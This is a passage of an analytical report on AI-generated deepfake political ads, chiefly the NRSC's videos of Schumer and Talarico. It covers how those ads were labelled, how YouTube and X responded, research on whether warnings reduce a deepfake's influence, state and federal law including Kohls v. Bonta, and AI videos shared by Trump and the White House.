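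Rodriguez more or less conceded this in the statement to NPR, which said that the video lets voters see and hear "how proud he is of his shutdown". Schumer's printed sentence expresses no pride. Viewers get it from the face the committee made, so the video shows how proud the NRSC thinks he is.

Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley who studies manipulated media, told NPR that the committee could have put the quote over a picture of Schumer, "as is often done". In his view, nobody can reasonably argue that a deepfake is the same thing. Gizmodo suggested another traditional method, having someone read the quote in a scary voice. With either method, viewers can tell Schumer's words from what the ad added, such as a narrator's tone.

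The committee's best reply is that few people will watch a quote shown only as a caption. Rodriguez's figures support this, and reaching more people with a quote does not distort it. If the synthetic face only attracted attention, the defence would be fairly strong. The super PAC Never Back Down came close to this limited use in 2023, when it had a cloned voice read out Trump's real post. An ad in which the synthetic Schumer delivered his line plainly and then disappeared from the screen would have been about as defensible. The actual ad ends on an expression Schumer isn't known to have worn, while the narrator explains what it means.

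The "AI GENERATED" notice helps viewers less than the committee suggests, even those who see it. It was small and sat in a corner, and Farid thought people scrolling through their feeds would easily overlook it. Viewers who read it learn that software made the picture, but not that the sentence is real, that it came from an interview with no published recording, or that the smile was added. They might well conclude that Schumer never said the sentence, which is the opposite of what the NRSC wanted. The screen had room for the line "Schumer's words, from a print interview", which would have prevented this.

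A viewer who took the video for real would be right that Schumer said the sentence, but would also think he had said it publicly, on camera, in the middle of a week of missed pay, and grinned about it. He had said it to reporters in his office a week and a half earlier. It is hard to know how many people made this mistake, but a good many could have, and the accuracy of six words doesn't show that nobody was deceived.

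Republican senators who spoke to NOTUS didn't agree on when such a video is acceptable. Susan Collins thought it might be if the committee had quoted Schumer accurately and labelled the AI, though she wanted to look at it further. Kevin Cramer was happy with AI when it is clearly fake and "meant to be humorous". The ad meets Collins's conditions but not Cramer's, because it was realistic, unlike earlier fakes of Schumer, including one that Trump posted. Josh Hawley watched a clip and called it "kind of on the border".

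Rodriguez told the Associated Press that campaigns will use AI-generated content and that "it's going to be up to legal and ethical parameters". Rodriguez also wrote on X, "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose." Neither remark addresses Farid's point about the caption. The statements to reporters return each time to the words and never mention the grin.

Farid also worried that leaders who post deceptive fakes, whoever they are, give the public a good reason to doubt the real footage they post. The Schumer ad is a small example. Its most persuasive footage, of a line of military families, was real, but a viewer who notices that the man in the hallway is synthetic has some reason to doubt that the families are real too.

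### Talarico's "dramatic reading"

James Talarico, a Texas state representative who is training to be a Presbyterian minister, won the Democratic nomination for the Senate in early March 2026. On 11 March the NRSC gave its new ad about him to the Washington Examiner, whose article *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) linked it to the Schumer video.

In the 85-second ad, a synthetic Talarico in a blazer and open-collared shirt stands beaming in front of a Texas flag while an announcer introduces "a dramatic reading of James Talarico's most memorable tweets". As he reads five passages to the camera, the tweets appear over his mouth and a deep, echoing voice repeats certain phrases. The last tweet ends with a scream, a popular sound effect that TikTok users add to clips of people failing. Flugrath argues that these choices are meant to make a fairly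 ordinary man seem "off".

The Talarico ad is in some ways more honest than the Schumer ad, because the announcer states the source and viewers can read the posts. *'This Should Be Illegal'* (Common Dreams, 2026) and *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) both confirmed that the posts are genuine. But Talarico had never read them out for the camera, and the synthetic version of him does more than read them. The table lists his part in the order of the committee's own transcript.

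| What the synthetic Talarico says | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "Oh I remember this one." | Invented |
| "Radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country." | Post from 2021 |
| "So true, so true." | Invented |
| "Oh I love this one too!" | Invented |
| His office has put pronouns on its business cards, to make trans Texans welcome | Post from 2021 |
| "Oh this one is touching." | Invented |
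| Christians used scripture to justify bullying trans kids, and he told them "God is non-binary" | Post from 2021, about a speech he gave |
| "There but for the grace of God go I", then a passage on how white boys become radicalised | Post from 2021, in the same thread as the one on white men |
| "Should have been a preacher." | Invented |
| "Oh and best for last!" | Invented |
| He was the only teenage boy at a Planned Parenthood march in 2004 | Post from 2013 |

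The committee invented six of the synthetic Talarico's remarks. They total 30 of his roughly 170 words, or about one in six.

### What the posts meant

The post about white men came after a gunman killed eight people at three Atlanta spas in March 2021. According to Fox News, Talarico led up to it by listing victims, who were Black people in a church, Mexican Americans in a store and Asian Americans in a spa. The Texas Tribune (2026) explained that his next tweet linked to an article about a Department of Homeland Security report from Trump's first term, which found white supremacist extremists to be the deadliest domestic terror threat. Talarico was summarising a government finding about a particular kind of extremist, even if one dislikes how he put it.

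The word "radicalized" limits Talarico's claim. The synthetic Talarico says it, but the echoing voice then repeats only "white men". The NRSC's press release also dropped the word, accusing him of "calling white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat to our country". The committee's most serious misquotation of Talarico is therefore in its written release, not in the AI-generated speech. The release also accuses him of "advocating for open borders", though none of the posts in the ad is about the border.

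The ad also changed Talarico's meaning by reordering his posts. In the original thread, he followed the line about radicalised white men with "There but for the grace of God go I", and said that as a white man he was "susceptible to the same radicalization". He meant the kind that produces mass shooters, and he was expressing some sympathy for boys who get drawn into it. The ad-makers moved this passage to right after the post about Christians and trans children. Although every word is his, a viewer hearing "the same radicalization" at that point would naturally think he was talking about Christians.

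The committee could probably have used a real recording for one of the lines. Talarico said that God is nonbinary in a speech on the floor of the Texas House, which streams its debates. He was opposing a bill on transgender athletes, and has since said that he meant the phrase to be provocative and that his point was that "God is beyond gender". A clip of the speech would have shown a legislator arguing from Genesis in a debate, whereas the synthetic Talarico appears in front of the flag and seems amused by his old remark.

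### The invented asides

The short asides matter because they attribute current opinions to Talarico. A post from 2021 is evidence of what he thought in 2021, but "So true" and "I love this one too" present him as praising the posts in March 2026. The real Talarico was expressing a different opinion at about the same time. After the primary, he told The New York Times that he stood by the principles behind the posts. He added, in remarks that The Texas Tribune reported, "But I probably would have said them differently."

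The ad replaces the partial regret with delight, and a voter could reasonably care about that difference. Plenty of people forgive a politician for an old tweet, but fewer would if the politician reread it with delight.

Dale asked the committee about the problem. A source familiar with the NRSC's thinking said, "These are Talarico's real words", and that all the committee had done was "visualize them for voters using a modern tool, within all legal and ethical parameters". Asked about the extra commentary, the source had no comment. Rodriguez said in an emailed statement that Democrats were "panicking after hearing James Talarico's own words". The press release makes the same claim, describing the video as Talarico "reading his own words", but this is false for the six asides.

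The committee could have made a better defence by arguing that the ad is a comic sketch, and that comic sketches include patter. Few people would treat "Oh and best for last!" as a statement of policy. "Should have been a preacher" is an odd line for a seminarian who was giving sermons in 2019, so anyone who knows Talarico might take it as a deliberate joke by the writers.

But the format weakens this defence, because famous people do read old or embarrassing tweets on camera and joke about them, as Barack Obama did on Jimmy Kimmel's talk show. A candidate who wanted to pre-empt criticism of awkward posts might well record a video like this, with the same kind of chatter between tweets. The asides make the performance seem natural, and they are also the easiest part to remove. Without them, the ad would have shown a synthetic Talarico reading real posts, and the committee's description of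 it would have been nearly accurate.

A later attack on Talarico invented much more but was probably less deceptive. In June 2026 Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, published an AI video of him in a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music*, singing about "changing the gender of all your offspring". Tuquero found that this misrepresents his position, since he says he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. But hardly anyone will believe that Talarico recorded the song, whereas many people could believe that he went through his old tweets and murmured "so true".

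### Eighty-five seconds to the camera

The synthetic Schumer spoke six words in an ad that surrounded him with news footage, while the synthetic Talarico talks for over a minute with little else on screen. According to Dale, no earlier NRSC ad had shown a fake candidate talking in a lifelike way for so long. Talarico was also on the ballot in 2026, unlike Schumer, who leads his party in the Senate. Many voters in Talarico's state were only just getting to know him, and for some the ad may have been their first introduction to the nominee.

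Longer deepfakes used to be easier to spot, because errors such as a stiff mouth or a strange blink add up over a minute. Farid looked at the Talarico video for CNN and found few such errors. He said the face and voice were "very good", with "a slight misalignment between audio and video". He called the ad "hyper-realistic" and doubted that most people would immediately know it was fake. The tweets on the screen may also have made the fake harder to spot, since they cover the mouth, where a mismatch between sound and picture shows most.

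Farid also addressed the "own words" defence. He said that even if the tweets are real, seeing the candidate read them "lands differently", and one can reasonably call that deceptive. He admitted that he missed the AI notice the first time he watched. This is useful evidence because Farid examines fakes for a living and a reporter had presumably told him what he was about to see.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, saying in *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections* that voters have "no realistic way" to understand that they are watching a fake, and calling the notice "sort of like an admission of wrongdoing". The first claim is too strong for this ad. An announcer calls it a dramatic reading, strange voices echo through it, and it ends with a scream. Somebody who watches the whole ad with the sound on gets several hints that the real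 Talarico wasn't involved, but there are almost none for somebody who sees ten seconds of it in a feed, perhaps after another user has cut and reposted it.

JT Ennis, a spokesperson for Talarico, accused Republicans of "making deepfake AI videos to mislead Texans". The campaign didn't disown the posts, and Flugrath thought it shouldn't. He argued that the NRSC had broken a basic rule of persuasion by letting an opponent "tell a strong moral story in their own words". For example, Senate Republicans had recently circulated a clip of Talarico comparing Christ to a deported immigrant. He reposted it with the comment "I approve this message", and his post did about six times as well as theirs. That response is harder to repeat with the NRSC's deepfake, because by approving of the video he would also be endorsing six remarks that its staff wrote for him.

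### Graham Platner

The committee used the format again in April 2026, against Graham Platner in Maine. The Daily Signal described a synthetic Platner, shirtless and hunched over a laptop, typing nonstop while a voice much like his reads out old Reddit posts. According to the Bangor Daily News (2026), Platner wrote the posts 10 to 15 years ago and says he regrets them and meant them to provoke people. Ron Schmidt, a political scientist at the University of Southern Maine, told the paper that the ad is presented as a dramatic re-enactment "or whatever", but that viewers won't necessarily notice this and may think the video and audio are real.

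## AI labels, platform rules and the law

The NRSC could point to the AI labels on its videos when critics accused it of deceiving voters. No federal law required such labels, so the committee decided how they looked.

### How the committee labelled its ads

| Ad | Label on screen | AI line in the press release |
|---|---|---|
| "Democrat's Favorite Shotgun Rider" | Not reported | Yes |
| "No Thanks, Janet" | Not reported | Yes |
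| Schumer video | "AI GENERATED", small and transparent, bottom right | Yes, with a mention of the label |
| Halloween ads in Georgia, Maine and Michigan | Not reported | No |
| "Team Ossoff" | Small disclaimer at the bottom | Yes |
| "The Janet Mills Collection" | Not reported | No |
| Talarico video | "AI GENERATED", small and mostly faint, bottom right | Yes, with a mention of the label |
| Cooper bathroom clip | Joking disclaimer | Not reported |

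In the Schumer video, the label is part of a watermark with the NRSC logo. NPR describes the watermark as part of the fake footage, a sensible place for it because much of the ad is real news footage. But the synthetic Schumer speaks only twelve words and grins, so a label confined to those shots would appear for just a few seconds at a time.

According to Dale, the words "AI GENERATED" appear above the logo for about three seconds near the start of the Talarico ad. Once the synthetic Talarico is speaking, the text becomes smaller and fainter and stays that way for more than a minute. A slightly larger and darker version returns for the last five seconds. The committee therefore used more readable text for only about 8 of the ad's 85 seconds.

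The wording of the NRSC's label is better than its design. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI images, reviews earlier research which found that people correctly connect "AI Generated" with content made by AI, but take "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. The NRSC's phrase accurately describes how it made the footage and does not suggest deception, which benefits the committee.

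The disclaimer on the Cooper clip reads "AI Slop, obviously Roy Cooper has much tinier hands", according to Weigel. "Slop" is slang for cheap AI content. The line is an insult, but it may also be the most informative label in the series, because readers learn both that AI made the clip and that the man in it isn't really Cooper.

The committee wrote in its press releases for the Schumer and Talarico videos that each one "includes an AI disclaimer". Its releases for the earlier Cooper and Mills ads mention AI but no disclaimer, so it may not have labelled its videos on screen until the Schumer one. Press releases mostly reach reporters rather than viewers, and within a day Newsmax had covered "Team Ossoff" without the line about AI.

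There is no line disclosing the use of AI in the press releases for "The Janet Mills Collection" or for the Halloween ads in Georgia, Michigan and Maine, the last of which attacks Mills. None of these ads is known to have run without an on-screen label.

Other campaigns were often worse at disclosing their use of AI. Mike Collins's campaign put a small disclaimer on its deepfake of Ossoff, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) found that phone users could see it only by opening the video full screen and then tapping again to clear the caption. Ken Paxton's campaign disclosed only at the end of an ad that it had used AI to show John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat. The Texas Tribune (2026) pointed to other clear signs of AI in that ad, such as unnatural movements and faceless people in the background. Citizens for Sanity put no AI notice on its video of Talarico singing, according to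 Common Dreams (2026).

Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Dale that campaigns seem to be treating synthetic media less as something covert and more as something they can use openly "as long as viewers are told what they're seeing". The NRSC's ads fit that description if judged by the press releases, but less well if judged by what someone watching on a phone would notice.

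### What YouTube and X did

YouTube showed its own notice with the Schumer video, headed "Altered or synthetic content", with the text "sound or visuals were significantly edited or digitally generated". The NRSC couldn't make this notice fainter, but it is part of YouTube's page, not the video, so a copy posted elsewhere would lose it. The wording is also too general to show which parts of the ad are fake.

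The committee posted the same video on X, whose rules forbid users to deceptively share fake or altered media that is "likely to cause harm". The Schumer footage is obviously synthetic, but the NRSC could argue that it didn't share it deceptively because it had labelled it. Gizmodo's *A GOP Account Posted a Chuck Schumer Deepfake* pointed out that "likely to cause harm" is open to interpretation and that the post had only 364 reposts at the time.

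TechCrunch's *Senate Republicans deepfaked Chuck Schumer, and X hasn’t taken it down* quoted more of the policy, which counts media that could "mislead people" or "cause significant confusion on public issues" as harmful. A fake clip of a party leader gloating about a shutdown could plausibly do either. X had not removed the post or added a warning when TechCrunch published the article.

A 2024 copy of X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* reserves removal for severe cases, such as a serious risk of harm to individuals or communities. For lesser violations, X may label a post or warn people before they share it. In 2024, it labeled a doctored video of Kamala Harris "manipulated media" and left it online. The label came about a day after a reporter asked about the video, according to Mother Jones' *Elon Musk’s X Is Under Scrutiny for Disinformation Targeting Kamala Harris* (2024).

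By 2025 X seems to have become less willing to add labels. That summer somebody altered footage of Senator Amy Klobuchar at a hearing to make her appear to say vulgar things about the actress Sydney Sweeney. TikTok removed the clip and Meta labelled it as AI. X did neither and suggested that Klobuchar seek a Community Note, a correction written by other users, according to Particle.news' *Klobuchar Denounces Viral Deepfake, Presses Congress on No Fakes Act*. Given that response, it's not surprising that X left the Schumer video alone, since the Schumer quote was at least real.

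X had also told Senator Mark Warner in a letter that it would visibly label manipulated media that a credible source had debunked. The Schumer video does not clearly fit that description. Journalists confirmed that the footage was fake, but the NRSC had already admitted this, and the journalists found the quotation genuine.

Other users partly filled the gap. On the day of the release, the top comment under the video on X attacked the committee for using AI and had more than ten times as many likes as the video, according to The Daily Beast. Anyone who opened the replies would have quickly learned that the committee had used AI, though many people who watch a clip in a feed never open them.

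In March 2026 X announced a penalty for failing to disclose AI, but only for videos of armed conflict. Users who break the rule lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, according to eWEEK's *X Suspends Creators for Unlabeled AI War Content*. The penalty would not have affected the Talarico ad, which was not about war and presumably was not posted to earn money from X.

### Whether a warning removes a deepfake's influence

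Suppose a viewer does notice the label. Psychologists have tested what happens next, using warnings far more prominent than the NRSC's.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. The first two used a one-minute deepfake of John Carter, a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar as he admitted taking a bribe. The researchers made the video by swapping one actor's face for another's. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), where 0 meant it was impossible to say.

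The second experiment gives the clearest evidence because it compared several kinds of warning and included a control video in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

| What participants saw | Average guilt rating | Judged Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, warning about this particular video | 0.62 | 47.1% |
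| Control video | −0.29 | 10.4% |

The deepfake raised the average rating by 2.43 points over the control when there was no warning, and by 0.91 points when there was a specific one. The specific warning removed a bit over 60 percent of the effect. That figure is rough because each of these groups had only 34 to 48 people, but it suggests that the warning removed much of the effect, though not all of it.

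The video still influenced some people who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the specific warning said they thought the video was a deepfake, yet 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. The third experiment used an AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer admitting that someone had seen her eating meat. The share convinced by the video fell from 87.5 percent without a warning to 56 percent with one.

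Some of this may have an innocent explanation. Carter doesn't exist, so participants couldn't look him up or ask what else he had done. Someone who reads a made-up story and then sees a made-up confession may assume the confession is part of the plot, even if the story includes a deepfake warning. Clark and Lewandowsky accept they can't rule this out.

A larger follow-up had a similar result with a different kind of accusation. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. People read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. Warning viewers beforehand that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false" lowered their guilt ratings, but the ratings stayed well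 above those of people who had seen no video.

In the second experiment, some participants also heard a voice-over introduce the witness as a publicity seeker with past fraud convictions. Together, the voice-over and the warning cut the deepfake's effect by only about half, compared with an unwarned group who heard that she was a respected doctor. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in a story, and discarding the accusation would leave them not knowing who drove the car.

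Labels on political text seem to do even less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no evidence that an AI label made policy messages less persuasive, although 94.6 percent of the people who saw an authorship label believed it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found practically no difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot that identified itself as AI and one that identified itself as human, even five weeks later. This may be rational, because an argument about immigration can be good or bad whoever wrote it, whereas a fake confession is worthless as evidence once you know it's fake.

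The NRSC's labels are probably much weaker than the warnings in the video experiments. Spearing and colleagues showed their warnings alone for at least five seconds before the video began, and they note that real labels are often subtle and may go unnoticed. If a warning removed 60 percent of a video's influence on people who read it, and one viewer in four read the faint text in the corner, the label would remove 15 percent of the influence across the whole audience. Nobody knows what share of viewers actually read the labels, but it may not be high, since Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor, missed the Talarico label on first viewing.

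The experiments also differ from these ads in what viewers should disregard. Carter's confession was false within the story, so people should have ignored all of it. Schumer really did say his sentence, so a viewer who fully understands the label should still believe he said it but disregard the grin and the hallway. None of these experiments measured whether people can accept a quotation while disregarding the expression that came with it. The results apply more directly to the synthetic Talarico's invented "so true", which is a small false confession. Voters may also already have firm views of Schumer, and one short clip would presumably change those less than it would change their opinion of a stranger.

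Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor who studies deepfakes, told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers don't prevent false ads from persuading voters (Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026)). That is slightly too pessimistic for deepfakes, since a clear warning does reduce their influence. But a warning can also make people doubt real videos. When Clark and Lewandowsky put their specific warning on a real video, the share of people the video convinced fell from 89.7 to 65.8 percent.

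### Federal and state law

Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported that some campaigns disclose their use of AI voluntarily, but federal law doesn't require it. Congress has had proposals since 2023, when Representative Yvette Clarke responded to the RNC's Biden ad with a bill to require disclosure. Opponents think new rules are unnecessary. Neil Chilson, a technology policy researcher, argued in testimony to the Senate Rules Committee that election manipulation can be dealt with by emerging private norms and existing laws, which apply whatever the technology. He also warned against using AI as a pretext for limiting political speech.

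The closest existing federal rule does not help much here. It bars candidates and their agents from fraudulently claiming to speak for an opponent in a damaging way, and the Federal Election Commission confirmed in September 2024 that this applies when they use AI. But the NRSC is a party committee rather than a candidate, and it put its own logo on the videos. The rule mainly covers impersonating the sender of a message, which is not quite what happened to Schumer.

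In March 2026, Reuters counted 28 states with legislation on AI in political ads, and Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* put the number in effect at around 29 that August. Most of these laws require disclosure rather than banning content. Minnesota and Texas prohibit political deepfakes for a set period before an election, while Maryland prohibits them all year. Many of the laws cover campaigns but not ordinary social media users, according to Reuters, so a supporter may be free to crop out the label and repost the clip. Courts have barely tested these laws.

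Texas has one of the stricter laws. Since 2019, anyone who makes a deepfake video and gets it published in the last 30 days before an election there has committed a misdemeanor and risks up to a year in jail. The maker must have intended both to deceive and to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The NRSC released its Talarico ad on 11 March 2026, 237 days before the general election, so the date alone put the ad outside the law.

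The Texas law might not have applied even if the committee had released the ad in October, within 30 days of the election. Common Dreams reports that the law covers only state races, which would exclude a US Senate race, though Dale mentions no such limit. A prosecutor would also need to prove intent to deceive, and the committee could answer that it had labeled the ad "AI GENERATED" on screen and used an announcer, human or AI-generated, to call it a dramatic reading. The label is faint and may help the committee's legal defense more than it informs viewers. Texas legislators tried to drop the 30-day limit and require disclosure on paid political content made with AI, but their proposals failed despite some support from both parties.

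Georgia had no such law when the committee released "Team Ossoff", as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's columnist complained. Michigan did require disclosure, so the Halloween ad there may have broken the state's rules if the committee dropped the corner label from the synthetic Schumer, as it dropped the AI line from the release. If the label stayed, the committee probably faced little legal risk.

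### *Kohls v. Bonta*

Stronger state laws risk violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In September 2024 California banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about candidates during the 120 days before an election. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, sued the state. He had published a mock campaign ad in which Kamala Harris, in a cloned voice, calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk, who owns X, had shared the video.

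Judge John Mendez, of the federal district court in Sacramento, blocked most of the California law in October 2024. In August 2025, less than two months before the Schumer video, he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment. He acknowledged the dangers of deepfakes but found that California had restricted far more speech than necessary, given that people can answer false speech with more speech and sue for defamation.

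The ruling's treatment of labels is its most relevant part for ads like the NRSC's. California had exempted parody only if it carried a disclosure in text at least as large as any other text in the video. On Kohls's video, that disclosure would have filled the screen and left no room for the joke. Mendez thought the requirement drowned out the speaker's message.

A California trial judge's ruling doesn't bind courts in Texas or Georgia, but a legislature that required every deepfake to open with the five-second warning that Spearing and colleagues used would have to expect a similar challenge. A notice could take up much less than the full screen and still be clear enough that a forensics expert wouldn't overlook it. For example, the Talarico ad could have shown the darker text from its last five seconds for all 85 seconds while hiding almost none of the picture.

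### The Senate bill and the exception for parody

Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban deceptive AI media in political ads. Its co-sponsors include Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins. NOTUS asked all three about the Schumer video in October 2025. None had seen the video before the interview, and none was ready to say the bill would prohibit it.

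Hawley told NOTUS he thought the video was borderline, depending on whether it counted as parody, which the Constitution protects. He also wanted limits on AI generally, because otherwise "all of it's gonna be fake".

Klobuchar also called the question complicated because of parody. At a minimum, she wanted a law requiring such videos to disclose that they are digitally altered, "so innocent people don't see it and think it's real". The Schumer video already carried a disclosure, so such a law would have changed nothing unless it also set a minimum size or contrast for the disclosure.

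Collins thought the labelled video might be acceptable, but she also said she opposed AI in campaigns "unless it is prominently identified". A small transparent watermark isn't prominent, so the ad fails that stricter standard. Kevin Cramer, speaking about AI ads more generally, hoped AI would not become fair game.

The NRSC would have trouble claiming the parody exception for the Schumer video. Parody depends on the audience understanding that the target didn't really do what is shown, but the committee defended the video by arguing that Schumer did say the words and that voters deserved to see and hear him. A parody can contain a true quotation, but this video looks like a press conference and has few jokes apart from the grin. The Talarico ad, with its echoing voices and closing scream, has a better claim to the exception, even though its fake is more convincing and includes more statements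 that Talarico never made.

Another bill, the AI Labeling Act, which Senator Warner's office (2026) announced in June, would require AI-generated content to carry both a visible disclosure and a machine-readable one. Software can detect the machine-readable disclosure in the file, so a platform could show its own notice even when the visible one is too faint to read.

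## AI videos shared by Donald Trump and the White House

Donald Trump began posting AI-generated images nearly three years before the NRSC's first known AI ad. In *How Trump Is Using Fake Imagery to Attack Enemies and Rouse Supporters* (2025), The New York Times counted at least 62 posts with AI images or video on his Truth Social account between late 2022 and October 2025. At least 14 attacked opponents. Tuquero (2025), in *The AI president*, counted 36 posts since Trump's January 2025 inauguration. Of these, 21 promoted Trump or his administration, 12 degraded his opponents and 3 supported his policy messages.

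Trump posts under his own name on Truth Social, his own social network. The White House also runs official accounts, including one on X that had 2.9 million followers and at least 14 AI posts when Tuquero counted. Material often moved from Trump's account to the official ones, and much of it originally came from strangers.

| Date | What it shows | Account | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2025 | Gaza as a Trump resort | Trump's Truth Social and Instagram | Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen |
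| 20 July 2025 | Police arresting Barack Obama | Trump's Truth Social | Not reported |
| 29 September 2025 | Schumer insulting his party beside Hakeem Jeffries in a sombrero | Trump's Truth Social, then White House accounts | Not reported |
| 2 October 2025 | Budget director Russ Vought as the Grim Reaper | Trump's Truth Social | Dilley 3000 Meme Team |
| 18 October 2025 | Trump in a jet, dumping sludge on protesters | Trump's Truth Social | X user @xerias_x |
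| January 2026 | Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears (still picture) | Official White House account | Not reported |
| 5 February 2026 | Barack and Michelle Obama as apes | Trump's Truth Social | Not reported |

### Trump's own account

On 4 February 2025, Trump suggested moving Palestinians out of Gaza and creating a "Riviera of the Middle East". Avital and Vromen, who run a production company in Los Angeles, were testing an AI program at the time and needed a subject for an eight-hour exercise, according to NBC News' *‘Trump Gaza' AI video creators say they don't want to be the*. Their video shows Elon Musk eating pita, bearded dancers in bikinis, and a golden statue of Trump. Vromen put it on Instagram and took it down after about three hours. Neither man knows how it reached Trump, who posted it about three weeks later without a caption or credit. Fortune (2025) dates the post to 25 February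 and Schenk (2025), in *AI 'Trump Gaza' Video Published On Donald Trump's Official Social Media*, to the 26th, presumably because of time zones.

The makers called the video satire, though Vromen also liked the policy. The White House defended the policy and called Trump "a visionary", which treated the satire as promotion. Avital was unhappy and, in Reuters' *'Ban AI for political use,' says co-creator of Trump Gaza AI video*, called for a ban on political uses of AI. The makers had sent the video to friends who knew what it was, but it appeared on the president's account without a caption, so viewers could not tell whether it mocked the plan or promoted it.

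Unlike the Gaza video, the July video targeted an American opponent. In one scene, officers dragged Obama away in handcuffs while Trump smiled. The New York Times found Truth Social users who weren't sure whether it was real, including one who asked, "Did this really happen?" We can't tell from a few confused replies how many viewers believed it, but believing it wasn't absurd, because the president had publicly accused opponents of crimes before.

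Trump's account also posted a fake video of Nancy Pelosi complaining, with some swearing, that she could no longer get inside information because she had left Congress. Anybody who knew that Pelosi was still in Congress could tell the video was fake, but the joke works only if the audience accepts that she had traded on inside information, which Tuquero describes as unproven.

In late September the account posted, and soon deleted, a fake Fox News segment in which Trump promoted "medbeds", imaginary beds said to cure diseases. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said that Trump had seen the video and posted it, and that he "likes to share memes". It is unclear whether he knew that the footage of himself was fake.

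Trump posted the video of Schumer and Jeffries on 29 September, two days before the shutdown began and hours after meeting both men at the White House. In it, an AI copy of Schumer's voice says that "nobody likes Democrats anymore". According to Maher's *Trump posts racist, AI-generated video of Schumer and Jeffries*, the fake Schumer goes on to argue for giving undocumented immigrants free health care because the party could use their votes. Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, stands by in a cartoon sombrero and moustache while mariachi music plays. Straight Arrow News' *Trump posts AI video falsely showing Schumer, Jeffries denigrating Democrats* reported 23 million views.

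Jeffries called the video racist and told Trump to "say it to my face". The following evening, Trump posted Jeffries's televised complaint with four AI-generated Trumps added as a mariachi band. Vice President JD Vance called the videos "funny" and said Trump was "joking and having a good time", according to Axios' *Why Trump and Republicans keep sharing videos of Democrats in sombreros* (2025). A White House spokesperson said the sombreros would continue until Democrats reopened the government. Good Morning America reported that Vance laughed as he made Jeffries a similar offer in the briefing room.

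The Grim Reaper video, posted on the shutdown's second day, came from a group of Trump supporters led by the podcaster Brenden Dilley. During the 2024 campaign, Dilley wrote that "the truth no longer matters, all you have to do is go viral". Vought's office had just told agencies to plan permanent job cuts, so the video was a threat of sorts to federal workers as much as to Democrats.

On 18 October, the day after the NRSC released its Schumer ad, protesters held "No Kings" rallies across the country. That evening Trump posted a video of himself in a crown, flying a jet marked "KING TRUMP" and dumping brown sludge on a crowd in what looks like Times Square. Axios' *Trump posts fake video in "KING TRUMP" jet* (2025) reported a watermark crediting @XERIAS_X, and The A.V. Club's *Trump shits on No Kings protest* confirmed that an X user of that name had posted the video first. Most of the people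 under the sludge are anonymous, but TheWrap's *Donald Trump Shares AI-Generated Video of Himself Dropping Feces* identified one as Harry Sisson, a real commentator who criticises Trump.

The White House communications director, Steven Cheung, repeated the video's insult on X in cruder words and added a laughing emoji. When the singer Kenny Loggins objected to the video's use of "Danger Zone", the White House sent reporters a still from *Top Gun* captioned "I FEEL THE NEED FOR SPEED", according to the Associated Press' *White House responds to Kenny Loggins’ demand it stop using ‘Danger Zone’* (2025). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave a more serious defence, saying that Trump was "using satire to make a point", according to Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation* (2025).

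### The clip of the Obamas

At 11:44 pm on 5 February 2026, Trump's account posted a minute-long video of conspiracy theories about the 2020 election. It ends with a few seconds of the Obamas' faces on the bodies of apes, an old racist insult. The post stayed up for about 12 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Deletes Video Showing Obamas As Apes*.

In the first of two answers the White House gave that day, Leavitt said the clip came from a meme showing Trump as king of the jungle and Democrats as characters from *The Lion King*, and told reporters to "stop the fake outrage". The longer meme does show other Democrats as animals, but Trump's post contained only the Obamas. A county Republican party in Kentucky had shared the meme in October, and its chairman deleted it and apologised, according to ABC News' *White House takes down racist video shared by Trump about Obamas*.

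After Republicans began to object, an official said that a White House staffer had "erroneously" made the post. A source close to Trump told NOTUS that he hadn't watched the video beforehand. Trump also denied seeing the offending part, according to AFP's *Trump posts, then deletes, racist clip of Obamas as monkeys* (2026), and refused to apologise, saying "I didn't make a mistake".

If the staffer story is true, a government employee was posting to the president's personal account in the middle of the night. The New York Times had already found that in most cases outsiders could not tell whether Trump or an aide had posted an AI image.

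Tim Scott, the NRSC's chairman, was one of the Republicans who objected. He was "praying it was fake" and called it "the most racist thing I've seen out of this White House", according to WYSU's *Trump refuses to apologize after posting racist meme of the Obamas* (2026). The clip was wrong because it insulted the Obamas by depicting them as apes. Nobody believed the depiction, so a prominent AI label would not have made the clip any better, though whether viewers could believe a scene is a useful question for the NRSC's ads.

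### What the White House posted officially

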